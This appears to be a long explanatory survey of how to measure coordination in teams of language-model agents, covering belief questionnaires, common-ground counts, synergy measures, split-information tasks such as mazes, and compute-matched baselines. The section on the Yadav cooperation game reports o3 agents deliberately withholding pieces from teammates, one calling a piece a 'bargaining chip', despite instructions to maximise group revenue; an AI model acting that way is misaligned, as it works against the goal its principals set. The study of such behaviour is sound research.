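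One question comes from the AppWorld run in which the Spotify agent got a password instead of an access token. The model being tested sees the conversation up to the mistake and must say what the Spotify agent needs and what the supervisor should provide. In another question, a programming agent put a time with hours and minutes into a field that accepts only a whole hour from 0 to 23. The model is expected to state the programmer's false belief and say that the tester should check the field's format first. In these questions, the model must identify both the partner's belief and the action that should follow from it.

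Two people independently sorted 18 traces by whether they could become questions, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Both excluded the eight AG2 traces. They disagreed about one of the other ten, which gives a kappa of 0.84 for those ten. This is still high, but it is based on very few traces and doesn't show that two people would write the same correct answer.

Of the 39 final questions, 36 come from MetaGPT, 28 of them from runs with GPT-4o. None of the 86 MetaGPT traces from CodeLlama qualified, often because the agents repeated their prompts or got stuck in loops. The questions therefore cover failures by agents coherent enough for a reader to identify their beliefs.

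Ishfaq and Melo also tried to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the questions. The training changed the model so little that it gave exactly the same answers to 28 new questions as before, so the run is no evidence either way on whether such training helps. The run did reveal a problem with the scoring program, which compared the wording of each answer with a reference answer. The two answers that passed did so because they shared phrases with the reference, which doesn't show that the model understood the partner. A model annotator or a human reader could judge the meaning instead, though either would make some errors.

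### Common ground that contains errors

*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) measures agreement by counting the statements about the task that all members of a group accept, known as their common ground. In one task, three agents running on GPT-4o-mini work out the weights of five blocks. Another agent interrupts to make them reconsider their assumptions, and the researchers compared six ways of training it. They used GPT-4o to extract the agreed statements from the dialogues.

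| Training method for the interrupting agent | Statements agreed at the end | Wrong statements, average per turn | Agreed statements after a penalty for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse interruptions | 5.7 | 16.6% | 4.9 |
| FAAF, which also learns to recognise the disagreement behind them | 5.1 | 7.1% | 4.6 |
| PPO, a form of reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 7.0% | 3.3 |

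Groups with the DPO agent agreed on the most statements but also had the highest error rate. In the failed debates, too, agents often agreed before anyone had checked the answer. The penalised count doesn't fully separate agreement from accuracy, since DPO still scores slightly higher than FAAF despite having more than twice the error rate. Reporting the number of agreed statements alongside the share that are wrong is more informative.

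In a second task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over, the groups with the most common ground again did not perform best. Averaged over the dialogue, they had agreed on 21.0% of the possible statements, and they solved 36.9% of the puzzles. Groups with FAAF had agreed on slightly less, 20.1%, but solved 48.5%.

The count also depends on how often agents restate things. In an example from Nath and colleagues, a group agrees that the green block weighs 20 grams and that it doesn't weigh 30 grams. The second statement follows from the first but adds to the total. In another version of the experiment, they told the group's members to acknowledge each interruption without acting on it. This raised the common ground of groups with FAAF from 5.1 statements to 8.3. Nath and colleagues suggest that the members kept rephrasing and confirming the same claims, which the method recorded as more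 common ground.

Spoken agreement is thus weak evidence of a shared belief, particularly when the instructions encourage agents to acknowledge each other. Questioning the agents separately would be a useful check, because an agent that said yes only to be agreeable might answer differently when asked alone.

### Actions that complement each other

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) measures how agents' actions fit together in a game where they exchange no messages. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to equal a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't know how many other agents there are or what the others guessed.

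Suppose the target is 237 and every agent keeps halving the remaining range. All ten guess 25, for a total of 250, which is too high. They then guess 12, 18, 21 and 23, which are all too low, and 24, which is too high. No whole number lies between 23 and 24, so the group can't succeed if all the agents guess the same number. It could succeed if seven agents guessed 24 and three guessed 23.

Riedl ran 200 groups on GPT-4.1 in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the game's instructions. In the persona condition, each agent also had a character with an occupation and a personality. In the third condition, agents had personas and were told to think about what the others might guess and to complement those guesses.

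The main measure is how much two agents' current guesses reveal about their next ones. Riedl first subtracts a tenth of the target from each guess and then sorts the results into high and low. The information, measured in bits, has four parts:

total information = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundancy + synergy

Unique information is available from only one of the agents, redundant information from either of them, and synergistic information only from both together. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and the outcome to predict is whether the coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't help predict the outcome, but the two together determine it, so synergy is 1 bit. If the second coin is always a copy of the first and the outcome is whether they show heads, seeing either coin reveals the outcome, so redundancy is 1 bit and synergy is 0.

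Calculating the four parts requires a rule for one of them. Riedl's analysis of success uses a simple one:

redundancy = the smaller of I(1) and I(2)

synergy = I(1 and 2) − the larger of I(1) and I(2)

I(1) and I(2) are the information from each agent alone, and I(1 and 2) is the information from both together. Other rules give different values. If the outcome is whether two independent coins both show heads, these formulas give a synergy of 0.50 bits. Riedl and Rosas (2026) apply an alternative definition to the same case in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, and it gives 0.31 bits.

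A further test, applied to the whole group, takes the information that the group's current error gives about its next error and subtracts the information that each agent's guess gives about that next error. A positive result means that the group's current error predicts the next one better than the separate guesses do. A negative result is inconclusive, because when several agents' guesses give the same information, the formula subtracts it once for each agent.

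### Shuffled data as a comparison

These quantities can be above zero by chance, so Riedl compares them with values from shuffled data. One method shuffles guesses among agents within each round. This preserves each round's total but removes stable roles, such as one agent always guessing low and another always guessing high. The other method moves guesses to different rounds, which breaks the timing between agents. Riedl repeats the shuffling at least 200 times and subtracts the median shuffled value from the real one. For example, a group with a synergy of 0.30 bits and a shuffled median of 0.22 bits would have a corrected value of 0.08 bits.

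| | Plain | Persona | Thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Do three agents' guesses help predict the next group error? | No (p = 0.97) | No (p = 0.85) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Lasting differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

Agents told to think about others differed most from each other, and their guesses were the most closely related to the group's error. Plain groups had plenty of synergy, but their guesses were little help in predicting how far off the next total would be. More synergy therefore doesn't mean better coordination. The third condition had the fewest groups with significant synergy.

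The three conditions had similar success rates, so the measures found differences in process that the outcome didn't show. Riedl then tested whether synergy and redundancy predict success, controlling for condition and target difficulty. Neither did so alone, but their product did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). Each additional unit of redundancy multiplied the odds ratio for synergy by about 1.27. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs agents that respond to the same goal and also contribute different things.

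This is an association in a single game. The experiment randomized prompts, not levels of synergy or redundancy, so something else about a group could have affected both its scores and its success. Among the other models, groups of Qwen3 agents succeeded in 51% to 71% of their games, depending on the condition, but the test with three agents' guesses showed no sign of alignment in them (p = 1.00). Either these groups succeeded without that kind of alignment or the test failed to detect it.

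### Too few rounds to measure

Short games are a serious problem for these measures. If two agents each guess high or low, the pair has four possible states and 16 possible transitions between rounds, but a ten-round game contains only nine transitions. With so few, chance patterns would make the guesses look informative even if they were unrelated. A standard approximation puts this bias at about 0.7 bits, out of a maximum of 2 bits. With 100 transitions, it would be about 0.06 bits.

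Shuffled data have a similar bias, so subtracting their median removes much of the bias but not the noise. In the whole-group test, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence for an effect comes from combining all the groups.

Some results also depend on the method. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, one correction showed synergy between pairs in the plain and persona conditions but not among agents told to think about others (p = 0.99). Another correction, which compared the groups with agents that mechanically halve the range, showed synergy only among agents told to think about others (p = 0.025). Riedl regards the second correction as stricter, but the two lead to opposite conclusions about which prompt produces synergy.

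A game ends when the group hits the target, so successful groups produce less data. Groups that struggle have more time to develop complicated patterns, which can make synergy look like a cause of failure. When predicting success, Riedl therefore calculated synergy and redundancy from only the first ten rounds, and adjusted for the 23% of groups that had finished sooner.

Riedl and Rosas recommend checking the calculation on artificial cases with known answers, such as the matching coins, and repeating it with a second definition of redundancy. Most working teams would still produce too little data. The bus run, for example, has only six actions, and a developer would first have to turn them into numbers. The measures suit agents that repeatedly make the same kind of decision, such as what price to set or where to move on a map.

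### Three hard cases

An invented questionnaire shows how belief measures handle three difficult cases. Two agents separately answer ten questions about their task. In the first case, they have convinced each other of the same four wrong answers. In the second, they are specialists who each know five answers, say "I don't know" to the rest, and know which questions the other can answer. In the third, they are copies of one model that have never communicated. The last column compares each agent with its partner's counterpart in a different run of the same task.

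| | Same answer as partner | Correct, average agent | At least one agent correct | Knows what partner would answer | Same answer as counterpart in another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United on false beliefs | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Specialists | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Copies without contact | 90% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 90% |

The specialists score worst on agreement, although they are the only team with every fact it needs. Rewarding diverse messages would improve their score, but it would also reward agents that talk past each other. The specialists are a good team because each knows what the other can supply and together they cover all ten questions.

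The copies agree because they have the same training. The last column exposes this, and a developer can correct for it in the same way that kappa corrects for chance:

corrected agreement = (agreement with partner − agreement with counterpart) / (1 − agreement with counterpart)

The copies score (0.9 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 0. The team with the false beliefs scores (1 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 1, the maximum, because its members influenced each other. Detecting their error requires an independent answer key. The copies also do well on questions about their partner, because each can assume that the other would answer as it does. The developer can prevent this by asking about facts that only the partner has received and changing those facts from run to run.

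Goal scores are 0 in all three cases if the agents have the same goal. Riedl's measures have other limitations. Ten identical agents that keep alternating between 23 and 24 have a redundancy of 1 bit and no synergy, and they never reach 237. The redundancy here reflects a shared habit, but a shared error would look the same. Specialists that each repeat the same guess have no measurable information, because their guesses never vary. Riedl's separate comparison of the agents' average guesses would detect their roles.

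Goal scores measure whether agents' aims are compatible, agreement measures whether their beliefs are identical, and asking agents about their partners tests whether they know who knows what. Synergy and redundancy measure whether their actions depend on each other over time. None of these measures can detect correctness without an outside standard.

For agents with a common task, the most useful belief score may be a narrower one that measures what share of the facts an agent needs for its next action it has right. In the bus run, the planner needs the number of people and the number of seats, but not the parking charges. If it answers 120 people and 44 seats, it scores one out of two because it left out the staff, whether or not its final number of buses is correct. The score passes the comparison that the log metrics failed, but someone has to list in advance what each agent needs to know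 and which other agent can supply it. If the list doesn't identify who can supply each fact, a low score could just mean that the agent misread its own instructions.

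## Controlled tasks that isolate the cost of cooperation

In a split-information task, the experimenter divides the facts among the agents and so knows from the start which facts each agent needs and which agent can supply them. Experimenters compare the agents' score with that of a single agent that has all the facts, and attribute any drop to the need to cooperate. AgentWorld's tasks also force agents to cooperate, but they divide skills and equipment as well as information.

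### Two halves of a maze

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, developed the version that later studies build on. They generated mazes on a six-by-six grid and gave each of two agents a copy with about half the cells hidden. Together, the two copies showed the whole maze. The agents could write to each other in any form they liked, but they had to agree on every move, and they had at most 50 turns. A language model then extracted the agreed route from the conversation, and a program checked it against the maze. The main score gives partial credit:

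score = (length of shortest route − distance still to go) / length of shortest route

A pair that gets stuck two steps from the end of an eight-step maze scores 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models under three conditions: one agent received the full map, one agent received both half-maps, or two copies of the same model received half a map each. With the full map, about half the models scored nearly perfectly. Giving one agent the two half-maps significantly lowered the scores of about a third of the models. Having two agents cooperate lowered the scores of almost all the models.

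Some pairs failed because they described the maze differently. In one conversation, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as row and column, while its partner gave them as column and row. Neither agent noticed the mismatch because the start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order.

Scores also depended on which model spoke first. When the stronger model o3 worked with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 wrote first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. The models and the kind of information they held were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the conversation developed. Even a single opening message from o3 helped two copies of a weaker model, although o3 had seen only half the map and couldn't have given them the route.

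### The collaboration tax

*The Collaboration Tax* extends the design from mazes to 32 tasks. The tax is the average score of one agent with all the information minus the average score of two copies of that agent that each have part of the information. Dividing the tax by the solo score gives the share of solo performance lost.

The tasks have to meet four requirements:

- One agent with all the information should nearly always succeed. Otherwise, the tax also reflects how hard the problem is.
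- Neither agent's part may be enough by itself, or an agent could ignore its partner at no cost.
- A program must be able to score the answer from 0 to 1.
- The same content must have several natural descriptions, such as rows first or columns first. Otherwise, an agent could paste its part into a message and the partner could use it without any risk of misunderstanding.

The fourth requirement means the designers build some of the difficulty into the tasks. The size of the tax therefore depends on how easy they make it for agents to misread each other, and a figure from these tasks doesn't apply to a team with an agreed file format.

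The tasks fall into three families: spatial tasks, such as finding routes through mazes and street maps; relational tasks, such as answering questions about family trees and networks; and constraint tasks, such as scheduling meetings and packing items into bins. The researchers ran each of 11 models 50 times on each task in each set-up, for a total of 17,600 two-agent runs. In a control, one agent received both partial views and had to merge them.

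| Family | One agent, complete problem | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

On spatial tasks, the tax is 0.748 − 0.426 = 0.322, or 43% of the solo score. Merging the two views accounts for 0.748 − 0.699 = 0.049 of this. The remaining 0.273, or 85% of the tax, appears only when the views belong to different agents. By the same calculation, the tax is 0.200 on relational tasks and 0.129 on constraint tasks. All 11 models lost the most on spatial tasks and the least on constraint tasks.

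The spatial solo score of 0.748 is well below the near-certain success set by the first requirement. Much of the shortfall comes from the weaker models. GPT-4o-mini averaged only 0.575 alone across all tasks, so some of its pairs' failures probably came from poor puzzle-solving. The tax is easier to interpret for GPT-5, which scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 in pairs.

The researchers also report that the tax falls steadily as models become more capable, starting at about half the solo score for the weakest models. However, their chart orders the models by average loss, which would produce a steady decline whatever the models' capabilities were. Stronger models probably lose less on these tasks, as GPT-5's small tax suggests, but showing that the relationship has no exceptions would require a separate measure of capability.

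### How the solo control affects the tax

Agents in a pair can revise their answer each time they hear from their partner, so the researchers let the solo agent review its answer once before submitting it. The review raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only 0.006 and made no real difference to GPT-5's, but it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.899 to 0.945. Pairs of Sonnet agents averaged 0.869, so the tax for Sonnet is 0.076 with the review and 0.030 without it. The researchers write that removing the review would widen the tax if anything, but a lower solo score makes it smaller.

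Neither figure is the single correct one. Conversation can help as well as hurt, because a partner may catch a mistake that an agent would miss alone. The tax measures the net effect, so it can be negative. On constraint tasks, two Sonnet 4.5 agents did better than one, as did two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents. An ideal solo agent would never do worse than a pair, since it has all the pair's information and could work through the same steps, but real models often fail to use all the information they are given. The tax may therefore be small even when a pair has many misunderstandings, because useful second opinions can offset them.

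### Four stages of a conversation

To find out where conversations go wrong, the researchers had a language model describe 700 failures without a list of categories to choose from. They sorted the descriptions into 16 themes and then into four stages:

1. Grounding: every claim can be traced to something in one of the agents' views.
2. Querying: at least one agent asks its partner for a specific fact.
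3. Integration: before the decisive proposal, an agent writes out the combined facts.
4. Re-derivation: the agent receiving the proposal works through it again before either agent ends the conversation.

In a grounding failure on a street-map task, a Sonnet 4.5 agent listed walls it said it could see, but it had swapped rows and columns, and none of the transposed walls existed. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, which ended up in the agreed route. In another task, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent drew a combined map with a wall at one position, proposed a route through that position, and ended the conversation in the same message. Re-derivation failed because the partner had no chance to check the route.

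A language model labelled every run for the four stages, and four experts independently labelled 100 runs without seeing the scores or the model's labels. Cohen's kappa between the model's labels and the experts' majority label was 0.71 for grounding, 0.67 for querying, 0.73 for integration and 0.51 for re-derivation. The experts agreed with each other least on grounding, so the majority label is less certain for that stage. The model's labels rely on each task's known correct answer, so they may partly reflect whether a run succeeded.

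All four behaviours were more common in successful runs than in failed ones. They also tended to be missing together: 67% of failed runs lacked at least two, and integration was never the only one missing. But 12.8% of failed runs were missing none of the four, so the list doesn't cover everything that can go wrong.

The researchers then used a regression to predict the share of solo performance lost for each combination of model and task. Its inputs were features of the conversation, such as its length and how often agents agreed, along with the model's identity and the task family. On tasks left out of the fitting, the regression explained 47.5% of the variation (R² = 0.475). The largest positive contributions came from the identities of the weakest models, so this figure can't be attributed to conversation alone. When the researchers left out a model instead of a task, the regression still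 ranked the losses reasonably well but predicted their size poorly.

### Changing the prompts

Prompt changes test the four stages more directly. For grounding, agents had to cite a source for every number or position. For querying, they had to ask a specific question in their second message. For integration, they had to write out the combined facts before proposing an answer. For re-derivation, the partner had to show its own working before either agent could finish. The experiments used all four instructions together, then left out one at a time.

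| Instructions | Gain in score | Tax recovered, overall | Spatial | Relational | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.079 | 38.3% | 27.1% | 41.4% | 52.5% |
| Without grounding | 0.051 | 27.7% | 37.3% | −2.4% | 45.6% |
| Without querying | 0.040 | 18.4% | 12.1% | 18.4% | 28.2% |
| Without integration | 0.075 | 36.3% | 30.3% | 27.5% | 55.2% |
| Without re-derivation | 0.027 | 9.9% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 29.4% |

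The margins of error on the overall percentages are 13 to 15 points, so only the drop from leaving out re-derivation is clear. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is re-derivation for spatial tasks, grounding for relational tasks and querying for constraint tasks. But on relational and constraint tasks, leaving out re-derivation hurt performance about as much as leaving out the supposed bottleneck, and the margins of error on the relational figures are between 21 and 38 points.

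Integration was the strongest single predictor of the tax, yet leaving out the instruction to integrate hardly changed the result. Agents may integrate anyway when they have to recalculate the answer, or integration may just be a sign that a conversation is going well.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. In a separate check on 31 tasks, the four instructions raised the average score from 0.402 to 0.439, less than half the gain in the table. The agents took fewer turns but wrote 43% more text, so some of the gain may have come from more careful checking, which could also help an agent working alone. Giving the solo agent an equivalent checking instruction would show how much of the gain depends on cooperation.

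### Partial answers in larger teams

*Silo-Bench* uses the same principle for teams of 2 to 100 agents. It has 30 tasks at three levels of difficulty. On the easiest level, one agent can collect a result from each of the others, for example to find the largest number in the team's lists. On the middle level, agents mainly need information from their neighbours, as when calculating a running total. On the hardest level, such as sorting all the numbers, any agent may need information from any other. *Silo-Bench* tests three models and three ways of communicating: direct messages, broadcasts and shared files.

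The benchmark reports a success rate for exactly correct answers and a partial score for answers that are close or partly right. On the easiest level, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a success rate of 62% and a partial score of 88%. The researchers use this 26-point gap to isolate integration failures, where agents have exchanged enough information but combine it wrongly.

The gap can't isolate integration, because an agent with missing information can also get close to the right answer. Suppose ten agents have to add up their numbers, and one sends 2 while the others send about 100 each. An agent that never receives the 2 will still get a nearly correct total, so its partial score could be high even though communication failed.

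Logs from 301 runs, 153 of which succeeded, offer better evidence. Agents submitted before contacting enough others in 112 cases, failed to agree on an answer in 90, and got the answer wrong despite receiving all the data in 86. If these labels apply only to failed runs, about 76% of failures involved submitting too early and 58% involved a wrong calculation. Many runs had more than one problem. Agents often had trouble integrating the information, but more often they stopped before they had it.

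How the loss is expressed also matters for large teams. The table shows results for GPT-OSS-120B on the hardest level, where the amount of data grows with the number of agents.

| Agents | One agent with all the data | Team | Points lost | Share of solo success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.0% | 41.0% | 39.0 | 49% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 9.0% | 51.0 | 85% |
| 50 | 26.7% | 0% | 26.7 | 100% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0 | 100% |

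The relative loss grows to 100%, while the loss in points rises at first and then falls because the single agent also starts to fail. With 100 agents' worth of data, one agent can no longer solve the task, as the test requires, so the comparison reveals little about cooperation.

### When helping costs nothing

A team can also fall short because some agents don't help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studied this with ten agents and 100 pieces of information. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory listed who held what. Agents could ask for and send as many pieces as they liked, and the sender kept a copy. Sending a piece neither earned nor cost the sender anything, but the prompt told all agents to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asked for the pieces it needed, answered requests and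 submitted tasks immediately completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds, which served as the ceiling.

The response rate is the share of requests that agents answer truthfully, and it can exceed 100% if they also send pieces unasked. Pipeline efficiency is the share of tasks that agents submit out of those for which they have all the pieces. To separate willingness from skill, Yadav and colleagues also automated one side of the exchange at a time. The last three columns show output as a share of the ceiling.

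| Model | Response rate | Pipeline efficiency | Normal | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 108% | 100% | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 95% | 95% | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45% | 95% | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 68% | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 60% | 45% | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Teams running on o3 did almost everything right once a program answered their requests, so their low output under normal conditions did not come from an inability to ask or submit. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, did well when a program made the requests and poorly when it had to make them itself.

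Private notes that agents wrote before acting support the idea that o3 often held back on purpose. A search for preset phrases found mentions of withholding or bargaining in 39% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece "will be a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading. By contrast, the failed AppWorld login showed no sign of a motive.

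The separation is less clear for o3-mini. It normally answered 95% of requests, yet its output fell from 50% to 17% when a program made the requests. Unwillingness alone doesn't explain this drop. The program sent requests to every holder in every round, and the agents may have struggled to handle so many. Pipeline efficiency also reflects more than skill, since o3's rose from 45% to 100% when only the answers were automated. An appendix to the paper also gives much lower rates for the same o3-mini configuration (71% and 51%), so anyone using these measures needs to define the denominators carefully.

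A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output. GPT-5-mini also looked unwilling in the automated test, but step-by-step instructions helped it more (99%) than the bonus did (75%). The remedy that works best therefore doesn't reliably show the cause.

The researchers found almost no correlation between the models' general capability and their output (r = 0.16). With only eight models, the data are compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. Still, a more capable model can do worse, as o3 did compared with o3-mini.

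### One agent for everyone or one agent each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. It tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in four simulated settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar and group bookings. The coordinator did better in every setting. With the computing budget, Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value as a coordinator and 30% as a team whose agents could exchange messages.

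Part of this gap may reflect competition between agents, since the users wanted different things. The clinic provides a better test of divided information. Urgent patients need an appointment by a deadline, and someone has to move a routine patient to make room. In half of the scenarios, each patient gives all the relevant facts in one call. In the others, the facts arrive over two to five calls, which may reach different agents. The coordinator takes every call.

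| Model | Facts together: coordinator | Facts together: team | Facts scattered: coordinator | Facts scattered: team | Widening of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% | 25.0 |
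| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% | −1.2 |

The last column is the gap with the facts scattered minus the gap with the facts together. For three models, scattering the facts hurt teams much more than coordinators, which suggests that the teams failed to share or combine information. For Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max, most of the gap was present even with the facts together.

The logs help explain the Opus 5 result. In 57% of the cases where its teams failed to book a patient with scattered facts in time, the agent responsible had all the facts by its last action. Many agents chose a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. When Paliskara and colleagues told agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on facts from other callers and book before ending the call, the Opus 5 teams' success over all scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator had reached 84.3% without those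 instructions. A large part of the original gap therefore came from how the agents interpreted the clinic's priorities, though a coordinator might also have benefited from the same instructions.

In the group bookings, messages often arrived too late, a problem that counting sent messages would not have revealed. One user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of the completed team runs, another agent had sent the request to the booking agent, or the booking agent had it from its own user. But the request was in the booking agent's context when it booked in only 47% to 67% of runs.

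To test this explanation, the researchers reran failed cases but blocked the agent from booking until it had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without the block. The block therefore accounts for about 27 of the 73 percentage points, and the rest came from chance.

### What the gap still includes

Some of the loss in a split task may be due to the messages themselves, even if both agents reason perfectly. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, demonstrate this with a simple mathematical case. Alice knows b₁ and b₃, Bob knows b₂, and each value is equally likely to be +1 or −1. They have to choose between two actions, and the probability that action 1 is right is:

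0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃

Suppose b₁ and b₃ are +1 and b₂ is −1. The probability is 0.45, so action 0 is better. If they exchange only their preferred actions, Alice starts with action 1 because b₁ alone gives 0.70. Bob infers b₁, calculates 0.55, and also chooses action 1. He would have chosen action 1 even if b₂ had been +1, so Alice learns nothing from his choice and they stay with the worse action. If they exchange probabilities, Alice can infer b₂ from Bob's 0.55 and calculate 0.45. Across all possible values, exchanging only actions leads to the worse choice a quarter of the time.

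Longer messages don't necessarily solve this. In a version of the split maze, Shi and colleagues let each agent read its partner's entire response. GPT-5.4-nano solved almost none of these mazes, although it solved more than 85% with the whole map. Exchanging probabilities worked better after a program corrected them using past results. But the right move in these mazes was down or right 97% of the time, and for GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced other choices with an even split between those two moves did about as well. The improvement came largely from knowledge about the mazes, which neither agent had learned from the other.

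Agents in a team also have to read a growing conversation. In the baseline runs for the prompt experiment in *The Collaboration Tax*, conversations about spatial tasks averaged 36 turns and 11,500 characters. That is only a few pages and unlikely to exceed what the models can handle, but irrelevant or mistaken messages may still distract them. The control that gives a single agent both partial views doesn't test for this, because that agent reads no conversation. Replacing messages with unrelated placebo messages, as in a Hidden Profile experiment, can help separate the effect of the content from the effect of the extra text.

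Turn limits seem to matter little in the two-agent puzzles. About 4% of the completed runs in *The Collaboration Tax* reached the 50-exchange limit, and excluding them reduced the average share of solo performance lost only from 28.1% to 27.4%. The limit could matter more in large teams, where an agent may need to contact dozens of others.

Unwillingness is harder to rule out, since a pair scores the same whether an agent overlooks a question or declines to answer it. An experimenter could replace one agent with a program that truthfully answers every question about that agent's half of the problem. If the remaining agent succeeds, the replaced agent's answers caused the earlier failure, but if it still fails, it is asking the wrong questions or misusing the answers. The program should answer only when asked, because providing unrequested facts would change the task.

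### From puzzles to projects

Davidson and colleagues expect the gap to be wider in real work than in mazes. Programming agents that see different files have to agree on folder structure, package versions and coding conventions as well as on the solution. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports a consistent result from an experiment with more than 650 software tasks. Pairs of agents could edit code, run commands and message each other, but they did poorly when the researchers merged and tested their work. However, the researchers had chosen tasks in which the agents' changes were likely to conflict, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary projects.

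Real projects also offer help that was deliberately left out of the puzzles. A coding agent can often read its partner's code or run a test instead of asking. In the clinic, agents could leave notes in patients' records. With four of the five models, teams without direct messages did as well as or better than teams with them. An agent that misses a message may still find the information in a shared file, in which case poor conversation would do less harm than in a maze.

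Longer runs helped some models and hurt others. Yadav and colleagues repeated their game with 10 and 30 rounds. As a share of the ceiling, o3's output rose from 15% to 25% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 77% to 83%, while GPT-5-mini's fell from 66% to 39%. Some teams had time to recover from a bad start, and others fell further behind. Even 30 rounds of the same small task are a poor substitute for a project in which an early misunderstanding affects weeks of later work.

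For the largest projects, the tax may be impossible to measure because no single agent can do the whole job. A developer can still measure it on smaller pieces. For example, the developer can assign a two-file change to one agent, assign the same change to two agents with one file each, and compare the results. The developer can then repeat the comparison on longer chains of dependent changes, as long as one agent can still complete them, to see whether the difference grows.

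## Ruling out extra computation as the source of a gain

Split-information tasks measure how much performance agents lose by having to cooperate. Developers more often want to show that a team does better than a single agent, but such comparisons can mislead because the team makes many more model calls. Five agents that talk for two rounds make ten calls, while a single agent makes one.

Extra model calls can raise accuracy even if the agents don't communicate. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If it answers five times independently, the majority answer is right 68% of the time. A single agent can also improve by thinking longer before it answers. A fair comparison therefore needs a compute-matched baseline, which is a system without communication that gets comparable tokens, samples or other resources.

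### What has to be equal

"Comparable" needs a definition, since a team can match a single agent on one resource and exceed it on another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proposes recording six resources for both systems:

- thinking tokens, which the model writes while reasoning
- total tokens, including everything the agents read
- money
- time
- the number of independent samples
- calls to outside tools or checkers, such as unit tests

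Matching all six resources is rarely possible. For example, ten samples can run side by side, while the second round of a discussion has to wait for the first, so two methods can use the same number of tokens and take different amounts of time. The developer should choose which resources to match before seeing any results, and should leave unmeasured ones blank instead of entering zero.

The method, called Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation, also sorts baselines into four categories.

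| Category | Baseline | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A | One run of one agent | Whether extra samples or thinking caused the gain |
| B | A vote over several independent samples | Whether the two systems used equal tokens, time or money |
| C | A system with the same limit on a named resource | Whether the other resources differed |
| D | A curve of accuracy at many budgets, read at the team's cost | Whether resources not on the curve differed |

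A team can claim a gain only if it outperforms a baseline that used at least as much of every declared resource. A baseline rules out a gain if it used no more of any declared resource than the team did and performed at least as well. Any other result is undetermined.

Suppose a team scores 70% and uses 3,600 tokens per question, while a single run scores 60% with 500 tokens. The team's lead doesn't show that communication helped, because the team also used about seven times as many tokens. If a vote over seven single-agent samples scores 72% with 3,500 tokens, the team shows no gain over a single agent with similar computation. If the vote instead takes eight samples and scores 68% with 4,000 tokens, the team does better than that vote, although a single agent that used 4,000 tokens more effectively might still beat the team.

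### How many samples a discussion is worth

Giving the baseline one sample for each of the team's calls is not enough, because agents in later rounds also read each other's messages. If K agents talk for T rounds and each reads the others' messages from the previous round, the number of samples with the same total tokens is:

samples = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. If the question and the answer are equally long, r is 0.5. For five agents and two rounds, this gives 10 + 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20 samples, not 10.

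The same result follows from counting tokens. If the question and each answer are 400 tokens long, one sample uses 800 tokens. In the first round, five agents use 5 × 800 = 4,000 tokens. In the second, each agent reads the question and four messages and writes a new answer, using 400 + 1,600 + 400 = 2,400 tokens, or 12,000 for all five. The total is 16,000 tokens, enough for 20 samples.

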